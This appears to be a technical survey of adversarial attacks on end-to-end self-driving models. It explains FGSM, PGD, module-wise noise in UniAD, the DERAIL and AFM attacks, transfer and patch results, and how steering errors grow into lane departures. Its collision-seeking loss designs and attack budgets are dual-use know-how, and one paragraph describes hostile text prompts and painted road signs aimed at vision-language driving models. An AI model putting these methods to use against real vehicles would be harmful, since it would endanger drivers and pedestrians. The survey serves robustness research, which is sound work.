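# Adversarial perturbations against end-to-end driving models, and certified robustness by randomised smoothing

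## What an end-to-end driving model computes and what an attacker can change

An end-to-end driving model is a machine-learning model, trained as a whole, that turns camera images, sometimes with other sensor data, into a control command or a planned path for a car. An adversarial perturbation is a change to those images, often too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the model produce a wrong output, such as an incorrect steering command. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) traces a decade of adversarial attacks on models that handle separate driving tasks, such as traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation.

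The two main defences are adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Adversarial training includes perturbed images in the training data, which makes models harder to fool but doesn't guarantee how they behave in the worst case. Randomised smoothing combines a model's outputs over many noisy copies of each image, and a theorem guarantees, with high confidence, that no perturbation below a certain size changes the combined output. The usefulness of that guarantee in a moving car depends on what the model outputs and what the attacker can change.

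### From separate modules to one network

For more than two decades most engineers built self-driving cars as a chain of modules. Perception software found the other vehicles, prediction software guessed where they would go, a planner chose a path and a controller turned the path into steering and braking. Each module had its own objective and passed on its result in a form that people could read, such as a box around each detected car. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identifies three problems with this design: information is lost between modules, errors accumulate, and the modules' separate objectives do not together produce good driving.

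An end-to-end model replaces the chain of separate modules with one learned mapping. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system whose learned parts all serve a final driving objective, even if the network still produces maps or lists of objects along the way. During training, gradients flow from the error in the final output back to the raw input, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes, and an attacker can use the same path to work out which pixels to change. Defence is also harder, because many attack detectors examine intermediate results such as bounding boxes, which *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) notes that end-to-end pipelines do not supply.

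### The main forms of model

The simplest example is NVIDIA's PilotNet, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). This network of nine layers and about 250,000 parameters was trained to map one frame from one front camera to one number, 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius in metres. It uses the inverse because r is infinite on a straight road. A right turn with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, and left turns are negative. The network does not control speed, so an attack on it can only raise or lower that number.

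*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving model that uses cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. The model joins three camera views into one image of 704 by 160 pixels and turns the LiDAR points into an overhead grid covering 32 by 32 metres. Attention layers combine the two at several resolutions. The network then predicts four waypoints, positions the car should pass through next, and a conventional controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake. An attack on the cameras leaves the LiDAR data intact, which might help the model resist the attack, but how much it helps would have to be tested.

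UniAD, built by Hu and colleagues, combines the separate stages of a traditional driving system in a single network. Its parts track other road users, map the lanes, forecast motion, predict which areas will be occupied and plan a path. They exchange learned vectors, called queries, instead of finished boxes, and they are trained to improve the plan. At run time, an optimiser also moves the path away from areas that the network predicts will be occupied. Because those predictions come from the same camera images as the plan, the optimiser is not an independent safety check, and an attack that hides a vehicle from the planner could also hide it from the optimiser.

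Other planners choose among candidate trajectories. *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from 20 typical trajectories obtained by clustering human driving. It adds a little noise to them, refines them in two denoising steps to suit the scene, scores the results and returns the best. Earlier systems score a fixed list instead, one with 4,096 trajectories and another with 8,192. Generalized Trajectory Scoring (GTRS) is a more recent planner built around scoring candidates. Whereas an attack on PilotNet changes a single number, a slight change in these planners' scores can replace the whole path with another, such as driving straight on instead of changing lanes.

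The newest end-to-end driving models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which adapt a large model pretrained on images and text to output motion. SimLingo takes camera images and language and returns a trajectory. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tests Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters, about 40,000 times as many as PilotNet. The model plans 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds and generates a short explanation of its choice, such as that it is slowing because the vehicle ahead is braking.

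Not all end-to-end driving models are in use on public roads. As of March 2026, the clearest deployed example that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe is Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Version 12, released in 2024, replaced everything between the cameras and the actuators with a single network, supervised by a driver. In June 2025 Tesla also began a robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, with cameras as the only sensors and a safety driver in the passenger seat. Nebot and Berrio Perez contrast Tesla's end-to-end design with that of Waymo's driverless taxis, which combine cameras, LiDAR and radar. Mercedes-Benz with NVIDIA, and Rivian with Volkswagen, planned supervised end-to-end systems from 2026. Tesla does not publish its network, so Nebot and Berrio Perez can only suppose that the latest version mixes several models. Attack results on TransFuser or UniAD therefore apply to production cars only by analogy,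 and it is hard to say how good the analogy is.

### The perturbation and its budget

Write x for the input, a long list of pixel values, f for the model and δ for the attacker's change. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where D measures how far the output has moved and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest change that the attacker may make. For an image classifier, success is easy to define. An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, and a targeted attack succeeds if the model returns a label that the attacker picked in advance. A steering command is a continuous number, though, and almost any change to the pixels moves it a little. Someone has to decide how many degrees of steering, or how many metres of displacement, count as success. Studies decide this differently, so an attack success rate of 90% in one may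 be a weaker result than 50% in another.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of δ. Two norms dominate the literature:

l-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

l2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

A bound on the l-infinity norm limits how far any single pixel value can move, but not how many values can move. A bound on the l2 norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders, for example on TransFuser's camera image, which has 704 × 160 × 3 = 337,920 values, here scaled from 0 to 1.

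| Change to the image | l-infinity norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 18.2 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.7 |
| A patch of 50 by 50 pixels goes from black to white | 1 | 86.6 |

The first change is barely visible, and the last covers about 2% of the picture. A guarantee in one norm therefore gives little assurance against an attacker whose limits are better described by the other. Neither norm describes a patch well, because a patch covers a limited area but can change the pixels there by any amount.

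Attacks also differ in where the change happens. A digital attack alters the pixel values that the model receives. A composited patch is a pattern that researchers paste into recorded or simulated images without printing it. A physical attack changes the scene, or the light, sound or signals that reach a real sensor.

The attacker is also limited by what he knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A grey-box attacker knows only part of it, perhaps the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals. Yan and Yin classify black-box attacks by what the attacker can still obtain. In a transfer attack, he computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target. In a score-based attack, he queries the target and sees graded confidence values,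 while in a decision-based attack he sees only the final category. A steering angle is also a graded output, so an attacker who can query a driving model and read its steering learns more than he would from a category alone. Sahu and colleagues assumed the hardest conditions for the attacker, who had no access to the parameters and could not query the model.

### What is not an adversarial perturbation

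Fog, glare and sensor noise also change pixels, but nobody has optimised them against the model. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested only this kind of natural corruption and left gradient-based attacks for later work, although their tables label fog and darkness as "attacks". Over 1,996 recorded driving sequences, the average distance between Alpamayo's planned path and the path actually driven was 2.00 metres on clean images, 2.09 in dense fog and 2.30 under very heavy random noise with a standard deviation of 70. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and ignoring clipping at the ends of the scale, that noise is almost nine times as large in the l2 norm as a perturbation that moves every value by 8. The plans shifted between noise levels more than the averages suggest, but the noise still increased the average distance by only 0.30 metres. Computed perturbations do damage because of their direction,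 so size alone is a poor guide to harm.

A good result in bad weather is therefore no evidence of resistance to attack. Even performance on clean images predicts performance in bad weather poorly. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ranked driving models on clean images and again under simulated snow, and the order reversed in 17 of 55 pairs of models.

Researchers also use the word "adversarial" for staged dangerous traffic. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the tested model once through a piece of recorded traffic and noted its path. A prediction model then proposed 32 trajectories for a nearby vehicle, and the platform picked the one that best combined plausibility, an early collision and smooth motion. The vehicle drove that trajectory in the second run. The images given to the tested model still showed the surrounding traffic accurately, including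 any car cutting in, so the correct response changed with the traffic. An adversarial perturbation of the pixels changes the model's response but leaves the correct response the same.

An attacker can also give a vision-language-action model (VLA) hostile written instructions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite a benchmark in which corrupted text prompts degraded the trajectories of driving models. A pixel budget doesn't limit such an attack because it changes the language input. A command painted on a roadside sign would be a borderline case, since it reaches the model through the camera but affects it through the meaning of the words.

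### Open loop, closed loop and the scores

An open-loop test feeds a model fixed recordings and compares its outputs with what the human driver did, so a bad steering command has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated car and so determines what the camera records next. Bojarski and colleagues built an early closed-loop test by shifting and rotating recorded video to match where PilotNet had steered. Each time the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, they counted one human intervention and treated it as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90% autonomy.

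Most closed-loop studies use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and its driving score. This is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a coefficient: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. Sahu and colleagues blurred every fourth camera frame, as sound waves aimed at an image stabiliser might, and TransFuser finished its route with a penalty of 0.18. With these coefficients only one combination gives that figure, a pedestrian and two vehicles:

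infraction penalty = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18

driving score = 100 × 0.18 = 18

The model scored 100 without the attack. A digital perturbation with an l-infinity budget of 8, applied to every frame, reduced its score to 5.4, which corresponds to five collisions with vehicles and one red-light violation.

The score can be misleading when comparing attacks. Under severe simulated electromagnetic interference, TransFuser got stuck after about three metres (0.263%) of the 1,130-metre route. It committed no penalised infraction but scored 0.263, far below its score in the run where it hit a pedestrian. Interfuser, a similar model with an added safety controller, drove so cautiously without any attack that it timed out with a score of 74.24, yet it scored 100 under some interference settings. All these scores come from a single route, so small differences between them mean little.

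NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real recordings, sits between the two kinds of test. The model plans four seconds ahead from recorded images, and a simulator then executes the plan while the surrounding traffic follows the recording without reacting. Liao and colleagues call the resulting measures closed-loop, but the plan never changes the next image, so errors cannot feed on themselves. The benchmark's Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score, runs from 0 to 100. Geng and colleagues give its form:

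PDM score = (no at-fault collision × stays on drivable area) × weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort

Liao and colleagues report scores of 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, 84.0 for TransFuser and 83.4 for UniAD. The best model in Fu and colleagues' comparison of November 2026 reaches 91.27. Because the first two terms of the score multiply everything else, a plan that leaves the road scores zero for that scene, however smooth it is. When Fu and colleagues sampled six plans per scene from one model, they found scenes in which the best and worst plans lay within a metre of each other but their scores differed by 50 points or more. An attacker who can move a path by less than a metre may therefore be able to cause a large drop in score in some scenes.

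In open-loop work, collision rate is the share of planned paths that would overlap another road user's recorded position. In closed-loop studies it usually means the share of runs that end in a crash, so the two figures are not comparable. Fu and colleagues cite findings that in open-loop tests on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, a simple network given only the car's own motion matches camera-based planners, and that those planners barely get worse when their cameras are blanked. If a camera attack leaves the open-loop collision rate on nuScenes unchanged, the planner may have resisted the attack, or it may have been relying on the car's speed and heading.

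## How a change in pixels becomes a wrong command or path

An attacker who has a driving model's weights keeps them fixed and computes how the output changes with each pixel value. These rates of change, one per pixel value, form the gradient of the output with respect to the image, written ∇f(x). The attacker then uses the gradient to adjust the pixels and push the output toward a dangerous command or path.

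The method has to suit the model's output, which may be a steering angle, a plan built through several modules, or a choice among candidate paths.

### One gradient step or many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It relies on the fact that a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

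Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i, and d is the number of values. An l-infinity budget lets each value move by up to ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that its own gradient indicates:

δ = s · ε · sign(∇f(x))

If positive steering values mean right, s is +1 to push the car right and −1 to push it left. The predicted shift is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A single backward pass through the network gives all the gradients, so the attack needs little computation.

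FGSM, as usually applied to classifiers, follows the gradient of the training loss and so needs the correct label. A steering attack needs only a direction in which to change the output. An attack that maximises the squared distance from the original output, (f(x + δ) − f(x))², cannot start from δ = 0, because the distance is at its minimum there, so the gradient is zero and its sign gives no direction. Attackers avoid this by choosing left or right, aiming at a particular angle, or starting from a small random perturbation.

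Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + s · α · sign(∇f(x + δₜ)), −ε, ε)

The step size is α. The clipping, called the "projection", brings any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. A second clip keeps the perturbed image within the valid range of pixel values. For an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds ε.

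### Why many small changes add up

Take a steering model that really is linear. Its input is an image of 66 by 200 pixels with three colour values each, the size that PilotNet uses, which makes 39,600 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight has a size of 0.0001, some positive and some negative, and the output is an angle in radians. The budget is 8/255, about 0.031. Changing one pixel value by the full budget moves the steering by about three millionths of a radian, which is nothing. If every change has the sign of its weight, though, all the contributions point the same way:

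aligned signs: 39,600 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.124 radians, or 7.1 degrees

Now give each value a change of the same size but choose the sign by tossing a coin. Most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random signs is √n, not n, so the typical shift is

random signs: √39,600 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.0006 radians, or 0.04 degrees

The two perturbations have the same l-infinity and l2 norms, and to a person they would look like equally faint noise. Their effects differ by a factor of n/√n = √39,600, or about 199. For random signs to have the same effect, each value would have to move by about 1,600 steps, but pixel values only range from 0 to 255. This is why Alpamayo could tolerate heavy random noise.

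How serious a 7.1-degree error would be depends on whether it applies to the front wheels or the steering wheel. At the front wheels, it would make a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase turn in a circle of radius 22 metres. At a steering wheel geared at 15 to 1, the radius would be about 340 metres, so the car would drift gently.

A real network differs from this picture in three ways. Its gradients are uneven, and if only 1% of the pixel values had any influence, the factor would fall from 199 to about 20. Black or white pixels can move in only one direction. Most importantly, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the signs that were right at the start may be wrong halfway through. This is why PGD can improve on FGSM, which would already be the best possible attack on a linear model.

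In practice, PGD's repeated steps make the attack considerably stronger. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, varied the number of steps in an attack on GTRS-Aug, one of the GTRS planners, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. After 5 steps, the planner's paths led to collisions in 31.65% of the scenes tested, and after 50 steps, in 60.76%. Four steps can move any pixel value to its limit, so the later steps must have helped mostly by correcting the directions of the changes.

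### Models that output a steering angle

Early attacks on driving models needed a definition of success. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) describes two. One replaces the steering angle with a class (left, straight or right, separated by a threshold), so that attacks on classifiers can be used unchanged. The other keeps the angle and measures how much the attack increases the mean squared error. The research team knew of no earlier attack on a convolutional network that outputs a number rather than a class.

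In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020), Deng, Zheng and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, including a version of the NVIDIA design behind PilotNet, on 33,805 frames of real driving. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted steering angle by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. That threshold was roughly three times the networks' typical error on clean images, which was about 0.1.

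They compared five attacks. The first was an iterated FGSM aimed at a chosen angle. The second searched for a small perturbation that brought the output close to a target 0.3 away from the original:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ + J(f(x + δ), f(x) + 0.3)

where J is the error relative to the target. The third trained a separate generator network to produce the perturbed image in one pass. The other two were universal versions of the second and third, in which a single perturbation has to work on every frame. With full access to the model, iterated FGSM succeeded on 59.2%, 31.8% and 16.2% of images, depending on the network. Every other attack succeeded on more than 91%.

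Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to how the attacks search, but the perturbation budgets also differed. Iterated FGSM took five steps with a control parameter of 0.01, so no pixel value could move by more than 0.05. The generator could move a value by up to 0.3, and the search-based attack had no hard limit, only a penalty on the l2 norm. Because the budgets differed, the results don't show which attack is best, but they do show that regression offers no natural protection against attack.

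Deng and colleagues imagined malware that arrives with a software update and alters images on their way from the camera to the network. Optimising a new perturbation for each image added between 0.10 and 0.24 seconds per frame, a delay that a car's monitoring might detect. Adding a stored universal perturbation caused no measurable delay, and the attack succeeded on at least 96% of images. These tests used single recorded frames of 128 by 128 pixels, so they don't show how a moving car would have responded.

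### Noise between jointly trained modules

In UniAD an attacker can also aim at the learned vectors that the modules pass to one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, perturbed these vectors as well as the images. If Mᵢ is the i-th module and Qᵢ its output, the attacked model computes

Qᵢ = Mᵢ(Qᵢ₋₁ + Nᵢ₋₁)

where Q₀ is the camera input, the last Q is the plan, and each N is a separate piece of noise. There were five injection points: the images, the features of other road users, the features of the map, the predicted motion of other road users, and the car's own intended motion. Wang and colleagues left out the occupancy map, because UniAD uses it only in a final optimisation step through which gradients cannot flow.

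In each of ten iterations, the attack runs the whole model, sums the errors from all the tasks, subtracts a penalty for the size of the noise, and updates all five pieces of noise together with a PGD step. Wang and colleagues compared it with two image-only attacks that had a budget of 8 on the usual pixel scale. The tests used recorded nuScenes drives, and the planning figures are averages over the next three seconds.

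| Attack on UniAD | Recall of the tracker | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One perturbation for all images | 9.5% | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| A new perturbation for each image | 5.1% | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Noise in images and between modules | 5.1% | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

In the second row, the tracker lost nearly four fifths of the objects it had previously found, yet the plan got worse by only 22 centimetres. This fits the finding that planners tested on nuScenes can rely heavily on the car's own speed and heading. It also means that an attack can badly degrade a model's perception with little effect on its open-loop plan. In the last two rows, the tracker misses just as many objects but the planning error nearly doubles, so the extra error arises in the stages after tracking.

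Module-wise noise needs far more access than an image attack does. The attacker must write to the model's memory while it runs, and someone who can do that could overwrite the finished plan instead. Comparing the two attacks' strength is also uneven, because the module-wise attack has five perturbation budgets and the image attacks have one. There is also no natural scale for a "small" change to an internal vector. *RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark that includes a fuller version of the attack, applies the same limit to images and internal features for want of a better guideline. For an attacker who controls only the camera feed, the relevant figures are 2.90 metres and 2.27%. Module-wise noise is more useful for diagnosing where errors grow or for generating training examples. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses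 it to generate training examples.

*RobustE2E* also ranks PGD with an l2 budget as the weakest of its attacks, but that may be simply because the budget was so small. The benchmark sets the budget to 0.2 for every attack, regardless of norm. In an image with a million values, an l-infinity budget of 0.2 permits an l2 norm of up to 200, a thousand times the l2 budget.

### Planners that choose among candidate paths

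DERAIL, the attack that Bouzidi and colleagues published in June 2026, targets planners that score a list of candidate trajectories and return the highest-scoring one. These planners compute the scores from camera features and do not check the winning trajectory against a separate geometric rule, so they return an unsafe candidate if it gets the top score.

The quantity that the attacker has to overcome is the margin:

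m = score of the safe choice − score of the unsafe candidate

The planner switches when the margin m falls below zero. If no score can change by more than L times the size of the change in the features, the gap between two scores can change by at most 2L times that size. No switch is therefore possible while the change in the features is smaller than m/(2L). Bouzidi and colleagues present a change larger than m/(2L) as sufficient for a switch, but their derivation proves only that it is necessary. The main evidence that margins are small in real planners is that the attack succeeds.

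Picking the highest score creates a problem for a gradient attack. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the winner in place, so the gradient of the chosen path is zero almost everywhere. DERAIL therefore computes its gradients on a relaxed version of the choice, a weighted average of all the candidates:

relaxed path = Σ softmax(β × scoreᵥ) × pathᵥ

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger β concentrates the weight on the top candidate. DERAIL uses the average only to find a direction. It doesn't change the planner, and the tests use the planner's real choice.

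In a made-up example, one candidate keeps to the lane and scores 2.00, and another ends 3.5 metres to the left and scores 1.90. With β = 1 their weights are 0.525 and 0.475, so the relaxed path ends 1.66 metres to the left. A perturbation then lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06. The relaxed path moves by about ten centimetres, but the real output jumps by 3.5 metres because the second candidate now has the higher score.

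The attacker also has to decide which way to push. DERAIL maximises a weighted sum of three terms, where x is the distance forward and y the distance sideways at each point of the relaxed path:

forward term = mean of x − γ × sum of |y|

sideways term = mean of |y| + μ × largest |y|

braking term = −(mean distance between points) + λ × sum of squared changes in that distance

The forward term favours driving fast and straight, the sideways term favours leaving the lane, and the braking term favours slow, jerky motion. None of them uses the positions of other vehicles, so the attacker needs no labels. Collisions happen because a car that moves in these ways regardless of its surroundings is likely to hit something.

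The terms partly work against each other. In a test on a smaller set of scenes, Bouzidi and colleagues removed them one at a time. Removing the forward term cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 63.29% to 40.51%, and removing the sideways term cut its off-road rate from 40.51% to 3.80%. But removing the braking term raised the collision rate for three of the four planners, so the full combination is not the strongest attack if the aim is a crash.

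The main test used NAVSIM and changed only the front camera's images, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps. It covered DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. GTRS-DP scores 4,096 candidates by how closely they resemble human driving. GTRS-Aug (8,192 candidates) and GTRS-Dense (16,384) add learned scores for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and progress. Bouzidi and colleagues compared DERAIL with three generic attacks at the same budget. Untargeted PGD maximises the planner's training loss. The encoder attack pushes the camera features as far as possible from their clean values. DP-Attacker, which other researchers designed for robot arms, maximises the loss with the model in training mode. For diffusion models, that loss includes the error in removing noise. Each cell below gives the PDM score (0 to 100), followed by the share of scenes with an at-fault collision.

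| Planner | No attack | Untargeted PGD | Encoder attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 91 / 1.0% | 77 / 9.1% | 92 / 1.0% | 60 / 21.0% | 37 / 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 78 / 11.3% | 42 / 29.8% | 62 / 16.0% | 59 / 17.9% | 16 / 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 83 / 9.5% | 46 / 30.7% | 64 / 11.2% | 46 / 30.8% | 22 / 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 83 / 7.9% | 69 / 8.0% | 67 / 5.7% | 69 / 7.5% | 50 / 25.8% |

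DERAIL did the most damage to every planner. GTRS-Dense is the most telling case because DERAIL more than tripled its collision rate, while the generic attacks left that rate about the same or lowered it. Someone who tested GTRS-Dense only with the generic attacks could have concluded that it was fairly safe.

The likely reason is the one from the linear example, direction. Bouzidi and colleagues built a separate loss that measures collisions directly and compared its gradient with those of the two attacks. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, DERAIL averaged 0.354 and 0.502 on two recorded drives. DP-Attacker averaged −0.017 and −0.065. It was spending its budget on changes that had nothing to do with crashing. (The two attacks also start differently, DERAIL from zero and DP-Attacker from random noise, so the objective may not account for the whole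 gap.)

The attack success rates in the same study are much less informative. Bouzidi and colleagues count any fall in the driving score as a success, and the percentages are consistent with a count over about 70 whole recorded drives, not individual scenes. By this measure, DERAIL reaches 100% on all four planners, and the encoder attack reaches 44.29% on DiffusionDrive even though the planner's average score rose slightly under that attack. The study's conclusion also gives the highest collision rate as 60.4%, but that figure is the off-road rate of GTRS-DP. The highest collision rate in the main test is 50.7%.

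GTRS-Dense has the longest list of candidates of the four planners and lost the least, 40% of its score, while GTRS-DP has a quarter as many candidates and lost 80%. These results count against Bouzidi and colleagues' argument that longer lists are more exposed because they hold more unsafe paths with scores close to the winner's. The extra safety scores in GTRS-Dense probably don't explain the difference, since GTRS-Aug has them too and lost 73%. It is still unclear why some of these planners are more robust than others.

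Raising the perturbation budget above 8/255 adds surprisingly little. Against GTRS-Aug, the collision rate rose from 30.38% at 2/255 to 50.63% at 8/255, but only to 54.43% at 32/255. The choice of camera matters more. In a further test by Bouzidi and colleagues, attacking a side camera cut the GTRS planners' scores by 7% to 19%, compared with 47% to 74% for the front camera. DiffusionDrive lost about half its score whichever side camera they attacked.

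They also computed a single perturbation in advance and added it to every frame. It was weaker than a fresh perturbation for each frame on three planners, but on GTRS-DP it was slightly stronger, with a score drop of 75.6% against 73.8%. That should be impossible if the frame-by-frame attack had found the best perturbation for each frame, because the universal one was always available to it. So 20 steps of PGD had missed something, and the damage that an attack does is only a lower bound on the damage that its budget allows. (A patch version of DERAIL, composited onto nearby vehicles, did less harm than the digital one.)

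### Attackers with partial knowledge

DERAIL requires access to the complete model. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes a grey-box attacker who knows nothing about the later stages that plan the path, but can compute gradients through the model's Transformer backbone, the attention-based network that processes the image. The attacker still needs to know a lot, because computing those gradients normally requires the backbone's weights, not just knowing that the car uses a Transformer.

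Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM) alters the camera frame through an image generator instead of adding noise directly to the pixels. The generator is trained by flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity field that carries random noise towards realistic images. The attack first compresses the frame into a short code and runs the generator backwards to find the corresponding noise. It then makes small changes to that noise and to the velocity, runs the generator forwards in a single step and decodes the result into a new image. The attack passes this image through the backbone and measures how far the backbone's internal features have moved from their clean values. It uses gradients of that distance to improve the two changes, and the loop repeats 50 times.

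The distance weights features in the lower 45% of the view three times as heavily, because the road is usually there, and gives extra weight to regions that the Transformer already attends to. A further term keeps the spread of the code close to its original value so that the picture stays natural. AFM limits the changes to the noise and the velocity to 0.03 each, but neither limit directly bounds the change in pixels, which depends on the generator.

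Zeng and colleagues tested AFM on TransFuser and SimLingo. An attack succeeded if the new path led to a collision, left the road or strayed from the lane by more than a set distance.

| Model and setting | AFM success rate | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, complex traffic | 69.35% | 84.98% |
| TransFuser, common traffic | 88.24% | 92.03% |
| SimLingo, daytime | 87.14% | 95.48% |
| SimLingo, night | 85.98% | 97.03% |

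PGD was the stronger attack in every comparison, but a person could see its noise. On SimLingo's daytime frames, AFM scored 0.961 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, and PGD scored 0.795. AFM scored only about 0.88 on TransFuser, so "imperceptible" is a more convincing description of the attack on SimLingo. Both attacks worked on TransFuser even though its LiDAR input was intact.

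AFM disturbs the features without using the planned path, much as the encoder attack does in the DERAIL study, yet the encoder attack had no effect on DiffusionDrive's average score. The output stage is one plausible reason. TransFuser predicts its waypoints directly, so disturbed features can shift them continuously, whereas DiffusionDrive's choice changes only when the disturbance is large enough to overcome a margin. This remains a guess, because the two studies also differ in their budgets and in how success is defined.

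AFM's main weakness is its speed. Its generator works in one step, as Zeng and colleagues say, but the 50 rounds of optimisation take about 6.7 seconds per frame on an NVIDIA RTX 4090. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 200 frames and a car at 50 km/h travels about 93 metres, so the perturbed frame shows a place the car has already left. DERAIL takes 1 to 2 seconds per perturbation on a slower graphics card, which is also too long for live use. Zeng and colleagues suggest altering only occasional frames or preparing perturbations in advance. Altering only occasional frames would still require the attacker to finish each one before the car needs it.

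In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted only the written input to two Alpamayo models, by changing capitals, scrambling words and adding character noise. Their attacks had a success rate of up to 72% at shifting the trajectory, but this is not evidence about pixel attacks because they did not alter the camera images.

### Perturbations carried from one model to another

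Transfer attacks, which are computed on a substitute model, have mostly failed against driving models when the perturbation is digital and faint. Deng and colleagues transferred perturbations between three steering networks and found an average success rate of about 4%, although one combination reached 30%. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners. DiffusionDrive shrinks the camera view to 256 by 1,024 pixels and GTRS to 512 by 2,048, so the same fine pattern reaches their different image networks in different forms. The GTRS planners share an image network, and a perturbation made for GTRS-DP lowered the score of GTRS-Dense from 86.2 to 77.6.

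Zeng and colleagues claim robust transfer for AFM, but perturbations made on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser only 12.82% of the time. Perturbations made on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.68% of the time, but all six attacks in that comparison had success rates between 45% and 51%. One of them, which only alters colours, succeeded more often against SimLingo when its images came from TransFuser (45%) than when it attacked SimLingo directly (25% to 32%). This suggests that much of the 46.68% has some cause other than a transferred perturbation. For instance, SimLingo might have been less stable on images from TransFuser's data.

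Patches can transfer well between models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, placed patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards and tested them on three driving models that combine vision and language. A patch made for one model kept 73% to 91% of its effectiveness on the others. These percentages are relative to the patch's success on its own model, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4% and 13% above. The patches were also large, their colours could differ from the background by any amount, and an attack counted as successful if the model recommended an unsafe action in words. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore protect it fairly well against faint digital noise but much less against a conspicuous patch.

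## How errors build up or are corrected while the car drives

A driving model that runs at 20 frames per second replaces each output after 0.05 seconds. A wrong steering command that lasts for one frame barely moves the car, and the next command can undo it. A small error that persists is more dangerous, because sideways drift grows with the square of time.

### From a steering error to a sideways offset

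The simplest way to calculate the drift is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that the tyres do not slip. Suppose a car on a straight road has speed v, wheelbase L and a small constant steering error θ, measured in radians at the front wheels. Then

rate of turn ≈ vθ/L

heading error after time t ≈ vθt/L

sideways speed ≈ v × heading error = v²θt/L

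sideways offset ≈ ½ × (v²/L) × θ × t²

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and an error of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, the offset after one second is

½ × (20²/2.8) × 0.01 × 1² ≈ 0.71 metres

*WIP: End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems* (Liang, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.735 metres as the deviation that takes a car out of its lane on a highway. Without correction, an error of 0.6 degrees moves the car nearly that far in one second, but only 3 centimetres at 4 m/s.

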